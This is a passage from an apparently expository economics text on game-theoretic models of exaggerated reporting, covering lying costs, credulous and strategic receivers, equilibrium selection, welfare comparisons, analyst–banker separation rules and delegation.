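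In the uniform version of the game, only the equilibrium with the most intervals satisfies the condition. With N intervals, the lowest has width 1/N − 2b(N − 1). Type 0 gets an action halfway along it, and prefers that action to 0 as long as the action is no more than 2b, twice its ideal, which means 2bN(N + 1) ≥ 1. An equilibrium with one more interval exists only if 2bN(N + 1) < 1, so the lowest type wants to separate exactly when another interval is possible. Chen and colleagues prove that the same holds under a regularity condition that the uniform game satisfies, and that even without regularity at least one equilibrium satisfies the original condition.

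Suppose type 0 is in a pool that claims something above 0, but would rather reveal itself. It could claim 0, which is true and so has no lying cost. If the receiver never answers a lower claim with a higher action, her answer will lie between 0 and the action type 0 gets now. Any action in that range is at least as good for type 0 as the current one, and type 0 also avoids the lying cost, so it would switch.

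The only way to stop this is for senders in the lowest pool to claim 0 already. But then, when k is small, the claims in the pools above are too low as well. Otherwise, a sender at the boundary between two pools could pick an unused claim between theirs, incur a lower lying cost and get an action it likes at least as much. Chen and colleagues extend this argument up the scale to show that even the highest type would claim less than 1, and would do better to tell the truth.

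Their paper offers another reason for the condition, which does not involve lying costs. Suppose senders can prove that their type is no higher than it really is. For example, a committee that meets behind closed doors may want the public to think that it deliberated for longer than it did. The time at which it announces a decision proves that it deliberated no longer than that, but it cannot prove that it deliberated for long, because it could have stayed in the room after finishing. Such evidence eliminates exactly the equilibria that fail the condition, because in those equilibria the lowest type would use it, even though it looks useless to a sender who wants to seem better.

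Earlier attempts to choose among cheap-talk equilibria removed either too little or too much. Methods designed for costly signals restrict what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. They remove nothing here because, when messages are free, any equilibrium can be rewritten so that every message is used. Farrell's stricter test, "neologism-proofness", removes every equilibrium of the uniform game whenever there is more than one. Gordon and colleagues discard dominated strategies and reach the same equilibrium as the new condition, so the choice seems to depend less on one particular argument.

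The condition does not always leave a single equilibrium. If the type can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, each equally likely, and the bias is below 1/4, both full honesty and an equilibrium in which types 1/2 and 1 pool satisfy it. The argument from lying costs also assumes that better types never make lower claims and that the receiver never answers a higher claim with a lower action. Chen and colleagues say they do not know whether it holds without these assumptions. They extend the condition to a bargaining game in which one party talks before the other makes an offer that the first can veto, and there it favours the informative equilibrium if preferences are quadratic and types uniform. But the condition requires a lowest type, and they accept that in some games it is unclear which type that is. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) makes a similar criticism, that nobody has shown how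 to apply the condition to cheap-talk games in general.

### Other equilibria

By the theorem, some types must pool, but they need not be the highest types or make the top claim. For example, with b = 1/2 and k = 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which everyone claims to be 1/2. The receiver answers that claim with 1/2 and takes anyone who claims something else to be type 0, so no sender wants to deviate. In the equilibrium with a cutoff, by contrast, types below 0.16 reveal themselves and the rest claim 1.

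The equilibrium in which everyone claims 1/2 depends on the receiver's peculiar belief that someone who claims 0.9 is worse than someone who claims 0.5. Kartik rules out such cases with "monotonic D1", a refinement from Bernheim and Severinov. It requires that better types never make lower claims and that the receiver never responds to a higher claim with a lower action. She must also attribute an unexpected claim to the type willing to make it for the widest range of responses. Kartik proves that at least one equilibrium always meets these requirements, and that in every equilibrium that does, low types separate and high types make the top claim, except possibly for the cutoff type.

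The refinement rules out pools below the highest claim, 1. Suppose a group of types all claimed 0.8, and someone unexpectedly claimed 0.81. Under the refinement, the receiver would conclude that this was the best type in the group. The better types in the group would then all want to claim 0.81, so they would no longer pool at 0.8. A pool at 1 avoids this problem because no higher claim is possible.

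The same reasoning applies to claims in the gap between 0.90 and 1 in the example with b = 1/4 and k = 1. If a sender claims 0.95, the receiver takes it for the cutoff type and chooses 0.66. A sender of type 0.8 would then have a loss of 0.174, against 0.088 if it claims 1. Even if the receiver were less suspicious and decoded 0.95 with the separating rule, as type 0.71, type 0.8 would still prefer to claim 1. But if she thought a claim of 0.95 came from a type of about 0.9, type 0.8 would claim 0.95 instead, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. So the theory depends on receivers giving little credit for modesty near the top of the scale.

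The gap is probably the least realistic part of the prediction, because it depends on everyone knowing exactly what an honest report would be. Bertomeu finds that if senders have private standards for honest reporting, pooling at the ceiling can remain but the gap below it disappears.

Theorists mostly assume away equilibria in which better types sometimes make lower claims. *Pre-auction strategic communication* does so too, arguing that if a bidder wants to claim a certain value, a bidder with a higher value should not want to claim less. It also gives examples, in its auction setting, of equilibria that appear without the assumption and do not reduce to a simple threshold. The assumption is natural when lying is costly, since high types face lower lying costs for high claims, but the theorists' results depend on it.

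### Silence and vague claims

A sender in these models has to name a number. Real senders can often decline to comment, or say something vague and true, such as "between 0.7 and 1". Kartik allows both at no cost when the bias is so large that every type wants to be taken for the best. The equilibrium survives because the receiver takes a silent sender for the worst type, and a vague one for the lowest type the statement allows. Senders then have no reason to be silent or vague, and they make the same inflated claims as before.

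This connects two older results that seem to contradict each other. In models where senders can stay silent but cannot lie, the receiver learns every sender's type, because each type that stays silent looks worse than it is. In cheap talk with a large bias, the receiver learns nothing. Kartik's equilibria approach full disclosure as k grows, while for k close to zero every type claims to be the best and the receiver learns nothing. Other equilibria exist here, including one in which every type stays silent, which standard refinements remove.

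### Scales with room at the top

All this assumes that the best type would make the highest possible claim if the receiver already knew its type. This assumption fails on some scales. For example, an examiner may think that even the best script deserves no more than 80 out of 100, which leaves room to exaggerate by up to 20 marks.

Full separation is possible again if the scale has enough headroom, meaning room for claims above the highest type. Suppose types still run from 0 to 1. With b = 1/4 and k = 1, type 1 claims 1.248 under the rule, so a scale that goes up to 1.25 is long enough for every type to reveal itself. Inflation under the rule never reaches b/k, so headroom of b/k is always enough. When the lying cost is low, the scale has to be much longer. At k = 0.1, type 1 claims 2.63. Kartik's general result is that, for any given amount of headroom, all types can separate if the lying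 cost is high enough, but not if it is too low.

Bertomeu and Cheynel avoid the problem by putting no limit on messages. An institution that designs a grading scale cannot quite do that, but it can choose how far the scale extends beyond what the best work deserves. This helps only while everyone agrees on what the numbers mean. If examiners come to regard 100 as the honest mark for the best script, no higher marks are left, and the best candidates end up with the same mark again.

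## How credulous receivers act as a lying cost

A sender who faces no fine and feels no guilt may still have a reason to limit its claims. A reader might believe the report word for word, and too high a claim would then make her do more than the sender wants. If an analyst wants clients to act on 0.6 but reports "0.9", a credulous client will buy too much of the stock, and the analyst would have done better with her by reporting "0.6".

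### The believer's response as a penalty

Let α be the chance that a single receiver is credulous and acts on m, and let a be her action if she is strategic. The sender does not know which kind of receiver it faces, so its expected loss is

(1 − α)(a − t − b)² + α(m − t − b)².

Dividing by 1 − α does not change which claim is best, and it gives

(a − t − b)² + [α/(1 − α)](m − (t + b))².

This is the sender's loss in the lying-cost model with k = α/(1 − α), except that the penalty is measured from t + b, the claim the sender would most like a believer to accept, instead of from the truth. A one-in-five chance of meeting a believer is equivalent to k = 1/4, an even chance to k = 1, and a four-in-five chance to k = 4. Kartik and colleagues treat both models as cases of one payoff function, so one theorem covers both.

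A lying cost is lowest when the sender reports the truth, t. When the receiver may be credulous, however, reporting t hurts the sender, because a credulous receiver would then act b below the sender's ideal. Raising the claim from t to t + b brings her action closer to that ideal, and she overshoots it only if the claim exceeds t + b. Credulity therefore never produces honesty. As α approaches 1, the equivalent k grows without limit, but the claims approach t + b rather than t.

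The penalty also disappears if no action is too high for the sender. A salesman on commission who always wants a bigger order loses nothing when a customer believes too much. On a scale from 0 to 1 with b = 1, every type wants an action of at least 1, so a credulous receiver never takes an action higher than the sender wants. An equilibrium then exists in which every type claims 1, for any α. With a real lying cost of k = 1 and the same bias, the lowest types would still reveal themselves.

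### Exaggeration of b/α

Suppose that the scale has no top and that every type exaggerates by the same amount x. A strategic receiver subtracts x and acts on the true type, which is b below the sender's ideal. A believer acts x − b above it. If the sender raises its claim slightly, both kinds of receiver raise their actions by the same amount, which brings the strategic receiver closer to the ideal and takes the believer further away. The gain and the loss balance when

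(1 − α)b = α(x − b), or x = b/α.

The reporting rule is therefore m(t) = t + b/α. With b = 0.1, senders exaggerate by 0.2 if half of all receivers are credulous, by 0.4 if a quarter are, and by 2 if one in twenty is.

Exaggeration falls as believers become more common, although one might expect more gullible audiences to hear more of it. A sender facing many believers has a lot to lose by exaggerating too much. When believers are rare, the sender worries mainly about strategic receivers, who discount the exaggeration they expect, so it inflates its claims much further before the believers' response becomes bad enough to stop it.

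If a sender faces both believers and a lying cost of k(m − t)² that applies whoever reads the report, the same calculation gives an exaggeration of b/(α + k). Raising k therefore reduces exaggeration by as much as raising α by the same amount. If k is greater than 1 − α, the exaggeration is smaller than b, and even a believer takes a lower action than the sender wants.

The constant rule applies when the scale has no lowest type. If there is a lowest type, 0, and the receiver recognizes it, that type does best to claim b, because a receiver who believes the claim will then take that type's ideal action. For higher types, the amount by which the claim exceeds t + b follows the same equation as inflation under a lying cost, with k = α/(1 − α). The least-cost rule is therefore the lying-cost rule shifted up by b.

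With b = 0.1 and α = 1/2, type 0 claims 0.10, type 0.037 claims 0.20, type 0.114 claims 0.30 and type 0.302 claims 0.50. The exaggeration rises from 0.100 to 0.163, 0.186 and 0.198, so it has almost reached b/α = 0.2 by type 0.302, less than a third of the way from 0 to 1.

### One receiver or a mixed audience

An analyst's report usually reaches many investors, and the analyst may care only about their average response, because that is what moves the share price. If a share α of the audience is credulous, the sender's loss is

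(αm + (1 − α)a − t − b)².

Kartik and colleagues show that the sender again claims t + b/α but now gets exactly the outcome it wants. With b = 0.1 and α = 1/2, an analyst covering a company of type 0.5 claims 0.7. Half the investors act on 0.7 and half on 0.5, so the average action is 0.6, the analyst's ideal. The sender gets its ideal average for any share of believers α, since α(t + b/α) + (1 − α)t = t + b.

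An analyst with one client makes the same claim of 0.7, but the client chooses either 0.7 or 0.5, each 0.1 away from the analyst's ideal of 0.6. The expected loss is 0.01, or b²(1/α − 1) in general, so this analyst would prefer a more credulous client.

The comparison with a lying cost fits only the analyst with one client. In the mixed audience, the sender gives up nothing to keep strategic receivers from underrating it. It would claim t + b/α even if those receivers already knew its type, because it uses the believers' overreaction to make up for the others' caution. Its claims are false, but they are not inflated in the sense of exceeding what it would say to informed receivers. (Kartik and colleagues call any claim above the truth inflated.) The lowest type has no reason to claim less either, so the exaggeration is b/α from the lowest type up. All other smooth separating rules that satisfy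 the sender's first-order condition have better types making lower claims.

The result becomes implausible when few receivers are credulous. If 1% of the audience is credulous and b = 0.1, the analyst overstates the truth by 10, and the credulous 1% must act fully on that claim to move the average action by 0.1. Real investors would probably stop believing the analyst long before the exaggeration reached 10, and they might not have enough money to act on the claim even if they believed it.

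### Pooling when the scale has a top

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, solve the case of a single receiver who may be credulous when types and claims have a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, with b = 0.1 and α = 1/2, types below 0.76 claim t + 0.2 in their equilibrium and the rest claim 1. A strategic receiver subtracts 0.2 from any claim between 0.20 and 0.96, and answers a claim of 1 with 0.88, the average of the types that make it.

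A sender of type 0.76, whose ideal action is 0.86, should be indifferent between claiming 0.96 and claiming 1. If it claims 0.96, a believer chooses 0.96 and a strategic receiver chooses 0.76. Each is 0.10 from the ideal, so the expected loss is 0.10², or 0.01. If it claims 1, a believer chooses 1, which is 0.14 too high, and a strategic receiver chooses 0.88, which is 0.02 too high. The expected loss is the average of 0.14² and 0.02², which is also 0.01.

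The type above which senders pool depends on both b and α, but the number of pools depends only on α. There is one pool if α is above 1/4, two if it is between 1/12 and 1/4, three if it is between 1/24 and 1/12, and so on. The bias drops out because the exaggeration and the pool widths are all proportional to it. The table shows the equilibrium for a smaller bias, b = 0.02, calculated from Ottaviani and Squintani's formulas.

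| Chance of a believer α | Equivalent k | Exaggeration b/α | Cutoff | Pools above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 3 |

When believers are rare, the interval above the cutoff is wide enough to split into pools, each again 4b wider than the one below it. At α = 0.10, the two pools are 0.06 and 0.14 wide. As α rises towards 1/4, the lower pool shrinks to nothing, and above 1/4 only one pool remains.

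The cutoff is exact with one pool, but the cutoffs are approximate with several. Each pool needs its own claim so that strategic receivers can tell the pools apart, but a believer takes each claim literally, so the claims cannot have exactly the same effect on her. Ottaviani and Squintani assume that the claims are all extremely close to 1.

The believers are not completely credulous, because they treat any claim above 1 as a claim of 1. If they acted on a claim of 1.2, senders near the top could keep exaggerating by 0.2 and every type could separate. A larger share of types can also separate when the scale of types is longer. With b = 0.1 and α = 1/2, the pool is 0.24 wide whatever the length of the scale, so it covers 24% of a scale from 0 to 1 and 2.4% of a scale from 0 to 10.

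The weakest part of this equilibrium is at the bottom, where type 0 claims 0.2. If it claimed 0.1, a credulous receiver would take its ideal action. To deter that claim, a strategic receiver would have to respond with an action of at least 0.24. Ottaviani and Squintani go further and assume that she attributes any claim below 0.2 to the best type. The least-cost rule, under which type 0 claims 0.1, avoids this assumption and moves the cutoff by only about 0.00001. The strange beliefs therefore simplify the algebra, but the result at the top does not depend on them.

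Ordinary cheap talk can also survive if the strategic receiver holds strange beliefs after unexpected messages. Ottaviani and Squintani show that this is possible when α is small enough. For example, at b = 0.1 there is an equilibrium with two intervals, in which the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. Senders in the lower interval claim 0.15 and those in the upper interval claim 0.65, so believers and strategic receivers act alike and nobody exaggerates on average. With α = 0.1, a strategic receiver who unexpectedly reads "0.80" must choose 0.63, which is less than she would choose after "0.65". The sender then gets the same average action as before but with more spread, so it has no reason to deviate. Ottaviani and Squintani reasonably find these beliefs somewhat implausible, but because such equilibria exist, believers alone do not guarantee exaggeration.

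### Readers who discount by rule of thumb

Many people are somewhere between fully credulous and fully strategic. They know that analysts exaggerate, so they discount what analysts claim, but they don't work out the right discount. Kartik and colleagues allow for such partly credulous receivers, whose estimate is at or below the claim and rises with it.

On a scale with no top, this scepticism does not protect partly credulous receivers, because the sender can make whatever claim produces the belief it wants them to hold. Suppose that b = 0.1, that half of all receivers are partly credulous, and that they always subtract 0.1. The sender adds 0.1 to the t + 0.2 it would report to full believers. The partly credulous receivers hear t + 0.3 and act on t + 0.2, as full believers would. If they instead halved every number, the sender would double its usual claims, with the same effect. Strategic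 receivers know the rule of thumb, so they decode the higher claims correctly.

The argument requires the sender to know how receivers discount claims and to have enough room on the scale to offset the discount. If receivers always subtract 0.1 from a rating that stops at 1, no claim can make them act above 0.9. Kartik and colleagues point out that a limit on what receivers will believe has the same effect as a limit on the scale, so refusing to believe extreme claims can protect receivers when habitually discounting claims does not.

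### Honest senders make bold claims suspicious

In the models so far, every sender exaggerates when doing so benefits it. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) adds senders who always tell the truth. The sender may be honest or strategic, the receiver may be credulous or strategic, and neither knows which kind the other is. A claim is therefore evidence about both the sender's type and whether the sender is honest.

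Chen finds that a strategic receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. Suppose, for example, that strategic senders never claim less than 0.20. A claim of 0.19 must then be honest, and a strategic receiver acts on 0.19. A claim of 0.25 might come from an honest sender of type 0.25 or from a strategic one of type 0.05. If the two are equally likely, she acts on their average, 0.15. The higher claim leads to the lower action because it is less likely to be honest.

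These numbers illustrate only the receiver's reasoning, not an equilibrium. Some strategic senders would respond by claiming 0.19 too, which would make that claim less trustworthy and narrow the difference. Such reversals can still remain in Chen's equilibria. A strategic sender may prefer the bolder claim because believers respond to it with a higher action, which can offset the strategic receivers' suspicion.

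Kartik and colleagues describe a related model by Blanes, in which types are normally distributed, all receivers are strategic and the sender may be truthful. A higher claim again makes the receiver doubt the sender's honesty, and claims reveal the type only below a threshold. Models of lying costs commonly assume that a receiver never answers a higher claim with a lower action. Honest senders weaken this assumption, because a receiver who finds a higher claim too good to be true has good reason to choose a lower action.

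As honest senders and credulous receivers both become very rare, Chen's equilibria approach the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, and senders use only the top claims. Very small lying costs have the same effect.

### Thinking only a few steps ahead

The rule t + b/α assumes that strategic receivers know exactly how much senders exaggerate, and that senders know this. An alternative, level-k reasoning, assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. (Here k is the number of reasoning steps, not the lying cost.) *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) describes how it applies to reports like these.

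Reasoning starts at level 0, where the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects a level-0 receiver and adds b. A level-1 receiver expects a level-1 sender and subtracts b. A level-2 sender expects this and adds 2b, a level-2 receiver subtracts 2b, and so on. In cheap talk this back-and-forth never settles, but here each person stops at some step and assumes the other stopped at the same step or one step earlier. Lying has no direct cost in this account, and no receiver has to be fully credulous. Exaggeration stays limited because everyone's reasoning starts from the literal meaning of the claim.

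Claims alone may not distinguish the level-k account from the equilibrium with believers. If b = 0.1, level-2 senders exaggerate by 0.2, and so do senders in equilibrium when half of the receivers are credulous. The receivers' mistakes distinguish the two better. In the separating equilibrium, strategic receivers are always right and believers are always too optimistic, while in the level-k account even receivers who discount claims can be wrong in either direction. A level-1 receiver rates a level-2 sender 0.1 too high, and a level-2 receiver rates a level-1 sender 0.1 too low.

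The two approaches can be combined by assuming that senders know a share α of receivers is credulous but work out the others' discounting step by step. A sender who expects strategic receivers to subtract d does best to exaggerate by b + (1 − α)d. With b = 0.1 and α = 1/2, the exaggeration is 0.10 at the first step, then 0.15, then 0.175, and it approaches 0.20. With α = 1/20, the first three steps give 0.10, 0.195 and 0.285, but the limit is 2. The equilibrium is therefore a reasonable guide when credulous receivers are common, because a few steps of reasoning come close to it. When they are rare, it predicts enormous exaggeration, but only through long chains of reasoning that few people are likely to follow.

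Crawford reports that subjects in an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer mostly behaved like levels 1 to 3, and that senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than any cheap-talk equilibrium allows.

Mixing players with different levels of reasoning can also explain how strategic people are deceived. In 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and Germany concentrated its defences at Calais while the Allies landed in Normandy. Between fully strategic enemies, such a signal should convey nothing, and the receiver should ignore it. In Crawford's 2003 model, some players think only a few steps ahead, while sophisticated players know how common each level of reasoning is. If sophisticated players are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of receiver. A sophisticated receiver may be fooled as well, because she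 cannot tell this sender from the simpler ones who send the same message. The model is about intentions between opponents, so it does not carry over directly to analysts and clients, but it shows that the accurate decoding in the b/α equilibrium is not a general feature of games with believers.

### What if nobody knows how many believers there are?

Chen's model and the b/α rule both treat the share of believers as common knowledge, an assumption that Chen and colleagues state explicitly for Chen's model. A strategic receiver needs to know the share to decode a claim, because she subtracts b/α from it. Suppose that b = 0.1 and that the sender thinks half of all receivers are credulous, while a strategic receiver thinks a quarter are, and each assumes that the other agrees. The sender adds 0.2, the receiver subtracts 0.4, and she underrates the sender by 0.2. A small disagreement matters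 more when the share is lower. If the sender thinks the share is 5% and the receiver thinks it is 4%, the sender adds 2, the receiver subtracts 2.5, and she underrates the sender by 0.5.

The sender's claims depend on its belief about the share of receivers who are credulous, and that belief may be wrong. Kartik and colleagues note that there need not be any credulous receivers, as long as the sender thinks there might be. The mechanism therefore applies more widely, but the receiver's task is harder because she has to know what the sender believes about receivers, and she cannot learn that by counting the credulous ones.

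A receiver who is unsure of the share α of credulous receivers cannot recover the type from a single claim, as with an unknown bias. If α might be 1/2 or 1/4 and b = 0.1, a claim of 0.7 could come from type 0.5 or type 0.3.

Senders can also influence how credulous their audience is. An advertiser, for example, can hide a promotion inside a television programme so that viewers are less sceptical. In *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers* (Zhou 2022), the sender chooses the share of believers, at a cost that rises with the share. If strategic receivers can observe this choice, an equilibrium in which every type separates can exist when the scale has no upper limit. Zhou's condition for this equilibrium implies that the sender makes more than half of the audience credulous.

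If receivers cannot observe how much a sender spends on creating credulous receivers, full separation is impossible for any positive bias. Suppose strategic receivers expect half of the audience to be credulous and subtract 0.2 from the sender's claim. A sender with b = 0.1 could secretly spend nothing and claim t + 0.3. All receivers would then be strategic and would act on t + 0.1, the sender's ideal. The sender would save money and avoid the risk that a credulous receiver acts on the full claim. Strategic receivers would foresee this, so the equilibrium cannot hold. Credulous receivers can therefore discipline a sender only if it cannot secretly avoid creating them.

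The share may also depend on the subject of the report. In the experiments in *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022), receivers should have read senders' disclosures sceptically, but they were less sceptical when scepticism would have led them to think worse of themselves than when the subject was neutral. If this carries over to reports that can be false, even one person would need a different α for different subjects. Taken literally, the b/α rule would then predict smaller exaggerations on flattering subjects, where people believe more easily. If flattery is instead the most exaggerated kind of talk, that would be a reason to doubt either the rule or the assumption that the sender's bias is the same on every subject.

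## Who gains and who loses from inflated language

An exaggerated report can leave its reader perfectly informed and still burden its writer. It can also mislead one reader while helping another. We can compare the parties by their losses from the earlier sections, averaged over all types. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action that party wants, plus any lying cost for the sender.

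### What the sender pays

When the scale has no upper limit, a sender with a lying cost exaggerates by almost b/k. Strategic receivers subtract this and act on the true type, so the sender loses b² from the action and k(b/k)², or b²/k, from lying. If the receiver already knew the type, the sender would tell the truth and lose only b². With b = 1/4 and k = 1, exaggeration doubles the sender's loss from 0.0625 to 0.125 without changing what the receiver does.

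Kartik likens this waste to unproductive education in Spence's model, where workers who would otherwise be mistaken for less able ones get degrees that add nothing to their output. In the simplest version of that model, degrees only change who earns which wage, so workers as a group would be better off without them. In the reporting game, by contrast, information also improves the receiver's action, and the average sender benefits because it too wants the action to rise with its type.

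The table shows both effects on a scale from 0 to 1 with b = 1/4, where cheap talk conveys nothing.

| Lying cost k | Receiver's loss | Sender's lying cost | Sender's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.077 |

At k = 1, the sender loses 0.042 in lying costs but gains more from the better-informed action. Lying costs first rise with k and then fall, because senders exaggerate much less when the cost of lying is high. On a scale with no upper limit, lying costs fall from the start. Bertomeu and Cheynel likewise find that a higher lying cost reduces the sender's total penalties when the penalties apply only to lying.

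Lying costs help some senders and hurt others, which the average does not show. A sender of type 0.25 has an ideal action of 0.5, the action an uninformed receiver chooses, so it loses nothing under cheap talk but loses 0.107 when k = 1. For a sender of type 1, the loss falls from 0.563 to 0.176. Nearly all types below about 0.60 would prefer uninformative cheap talk, while types above that prefer lying costs.

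These are losses to the sender and not necessarily to society. Hours spent falsifying accounts are wasted, whereas a fine goes to somebody else.

### Credulous and strategic receivers

When the sender limits exaggeration only because the receiver might be credulous, strategic receivers learn from messages that mislead credulous ones. If the scale has no upper limit, strategic receivers learn the type exactly and lose nothing. Credulous receivers act on claims that are b/α too high, where α is the share of receivers who are credulous, and lose b²/α². Each credulous receiver therefore loses more when fewer receivers are credulous. With b = 0.1, the loss is 0.04 if half of all receivers are credulous and 0.16 if a quarter are.

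A ceiling on the scale shifts some of this burden from credulous receivers to strategic ones. Senders near the top cannot exaggerate by the full b/α, so credulous receivers overrate them by less, but strategic receivers can no longer tell these senders apart. Ottaviani and Squintani find that lengthening the scale helps strategic receivers and hurts credulous ones.

The next table gives the losses in their equilibrium on a scale from 0 to 1 with b = 0.1, for a sender who faces one receiver. The last row uses the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium.

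| Share credulous α | Credulous receiver's loss | Strategic receiver's loss | Average receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | – | 0.009 | 0.0003 |
| 1/2 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 1/4 | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| 0 | – | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

A population of only believers does better than one of only strategic receivers. Believers are always wrong by the same modest amount, b, but apart from that shift the sender tells them everything it knows. Strategic receivers are right on average but learn only whether the type is above or below 0.30.

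### Can teaching scepticism backfire?

Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that receivers' welfare rises with the share of receivers who are credulous. They infer that consumer education that warns people about biased advice can make the advice less informative.

Their argument treats each kind of receiver separately, but teaching scepticism turns credulous receivers into strategic ones. Suppose that teaching lowers the credulous share from one half to one quarter. A newly strategic receiver's loss falls from 0.035 to 0.005. The loss for those who remain credulous rises from 0.035 to 0.117, because senders now exaggerate by 0.4 instead of 0.2, and those who were already strategic also lose slightly more. Credulous receivers therefore have a good reason to learn scepticism, even though doing so makes other receivers worse off. The average loss rises from 0.018 to 0.033, so the warning holds in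 this example.

However, teaching the last quarter as well would bring the average loss to 0.031, slightly below its earlier level, provided people then played the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The harm to others also arises only if senders notice that believers have become rarer. Until they do, those who have learned to decode the claims gain and nobody else is affected.

A more serious problem is that the comparison assumes one particular equilibrium. Ottaviani and Squintani showed that ordinary cheap talk can survive when some receivers are credulous. At b = 0.1, their two-interval equilibrium still holds with a credulous share of one quarter or even one half. Both kinds of receiver then lose 0.031, so lowering the share from one half to one quarter changes neither loss. At a share of one quarter, credulous receivers do far better in this equilibrium than in the one with exaggeration, where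 they lose 0.117, but strategic receivers do worse.

The cheap-talk outcome is an equilibrium here only under odd beliefs, and in other games it is not an equilibrium even with them. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, study a manager who must choose one of three projects and a worker who knows which is best. In three of the four possible situations they want the same project, and in the fourth their interests conflict. If conflict is likely enough and every manager is strategic, there is an equilibrium in which the manager ignores the worker and always picks the first project. With even a few credulous managers, this equilibrium no longer exists, because a worker who knows that the second project is best for both of them earns nothing from the first and so can only gain by naming the second.

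The education paradox could therefore occur, but it is a weak basis for policy. It arises only if senders exaggerate by b/α and adjust when their audience changes, and if receivers do not settle into a coarser language that misleads nobody on average.

Reducing the sender's bias has no such drawback in the model. If half of all receivers are credulous and the bias b falls from 0.1 to 0.05, credulous receivers' loss falls from 0.035 to 0.009 and strategic receivers' loss falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Ottaviani and Squintani suggest cutting the links between experts and the interest groups that sponsor them.

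### Separating research from sales

The equivalent in a bank is to separate the analysts who rate companies from the bankers who sell those companies' shares. Kartik and colleagues observed that banks would choose to do this if every client were strategic and reports were cheap talk.

The bank keeps its analyst biased when most clients are credulous and makes the analyst independent when most are not. Suppose an independent analyst would report the truth and everyone would believe it. Clients would then act b below the bank's ideal, and the bank would lose b². If the analyst is biased, the reporting scale has no upper limit, and there is a single client who is credulous with probability α, the bank loses b²(1/α − 1). This is less than b² when α is above one half.

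A bank that cares only about the market's average response never has a reason to separate, because it can get the average action it wants at any positive α. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible case for compulsory separation, which would protect believers and, if the scale has no upper limit, leave strategic investors as well informed as before.

American regulators imposed such a separation after the dot-com boom. In 2003 and 2004, twelve investment banks accepted restrictions on contact between their analysts and bankers as part of a settlement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed in December 2025 to end the remaining restrictions (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a court has since approved the change.

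Much of the separation remains in force under Rule 2241 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, explains in *Time to Move On* that bankers still may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and that the rule covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in particular to dropping the requirement that a chaperone be present whenever analysts and bankers communicate.

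In the models, such a rule helps investors only to the extent that it lowers b. Rules on pay plausibly lower it, but some of the settlement's restrictions probably did not. For example, Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) describes one that stopped bankers from asking analysts for the dial-in details of a public call. Even if analysts were completely separated from banking, they would still have other reasons to be optimistic, including trading commissions and access to company managers.

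The models also assume that a report exists, but in practice somebody has to pay for it, and banking fees are one source of money. An SEC statement published by Markets Media attributes a decline in research on small and medium-sized companies since 2004 to the settlement. The timing alone does not establish this, and Cook attributes the shrinking coverage to a variety of factors. But if separation does reduce the number of reports, investors would have to weigh fewer reports against more honest ones. The rules may loosen further. In its October 2026 agenda, FINRA lists its research rules among those it plans to streamline and says that it is still gathering views.

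### Letting the sender decide

A receiver who distrusts a report can also let the sender choose the action. A manager, for example, might let a division head set the division's budget instead of asking how much it needs. The sender then chooses t + b, so the action reflects all of the sender's information but is always b too high. The receiver loses b² and the sender loses nothing.

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that delegation beats cheap talk unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the receiver's uncertainty. In the uniform game, delegation is better whenever cheap talk can convey any information. With b = 0.1, for instance, the receiver loses 0.01 by delegating and 0.031 by listening.

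Lying costs can reverse this ranking, making communication better for the receiver than delegation. With bias b = 1/4 and lying-cost parameter k = 1, the receiver's expected loss is about 0.003 when it listens to inflated reports, 0.0625 when it delegates and 0.083 when it acts without information. Kartik finds that communication beats delegation at every bias once k is at least 1/4.

Kartik proves part of this claim. When k is at least 1/4, there is an equilibrium with a single pool at the top, no wider than 4b. Types below the pool reveal themselves, so the receiver's loss is at most (4b)³/12, which is smaller than the delegation loss of b² for any bias below 3/16. For biases above about 0.289, delegation is worse than having no information, while any report is at least as good as no information. For biases between these values, he proves that communication is better than delegation once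 k is high enough, but the claim that 1/4 is high enough rests on numerical calculations.

Dessein's conclusion can still hold when lying costs are lower. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.02, almost every type claims to be the best. The receiver loses 0.027 by listening and would still do better to delegate.

Kartik compares communication only with unrestricted delegation, which is not the best a receiver can do. Ottaviani and Squintani cite a result by Holmström that a receiver who can commit in advance should let the sender choose freely up to a cap of 1 − b. At b = 1/4, the cap lowers her loss from 0.0625 to 0.042, which is still far more than the 0.003 she loses by listening to the sender when k = 1.

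The comparison also counts only the receiver's interests. At b = 1/4 and k = 1, the sender loses 0.108 on average when it reports and nothing when it decides. However high the lying cost, the sender's average loss from reporting is at least b², which is the two sides' combined loss under delegation. If they could bargain over who decides, with payments between them, they would often choose delegation even where the receiver alone would prefer a report.

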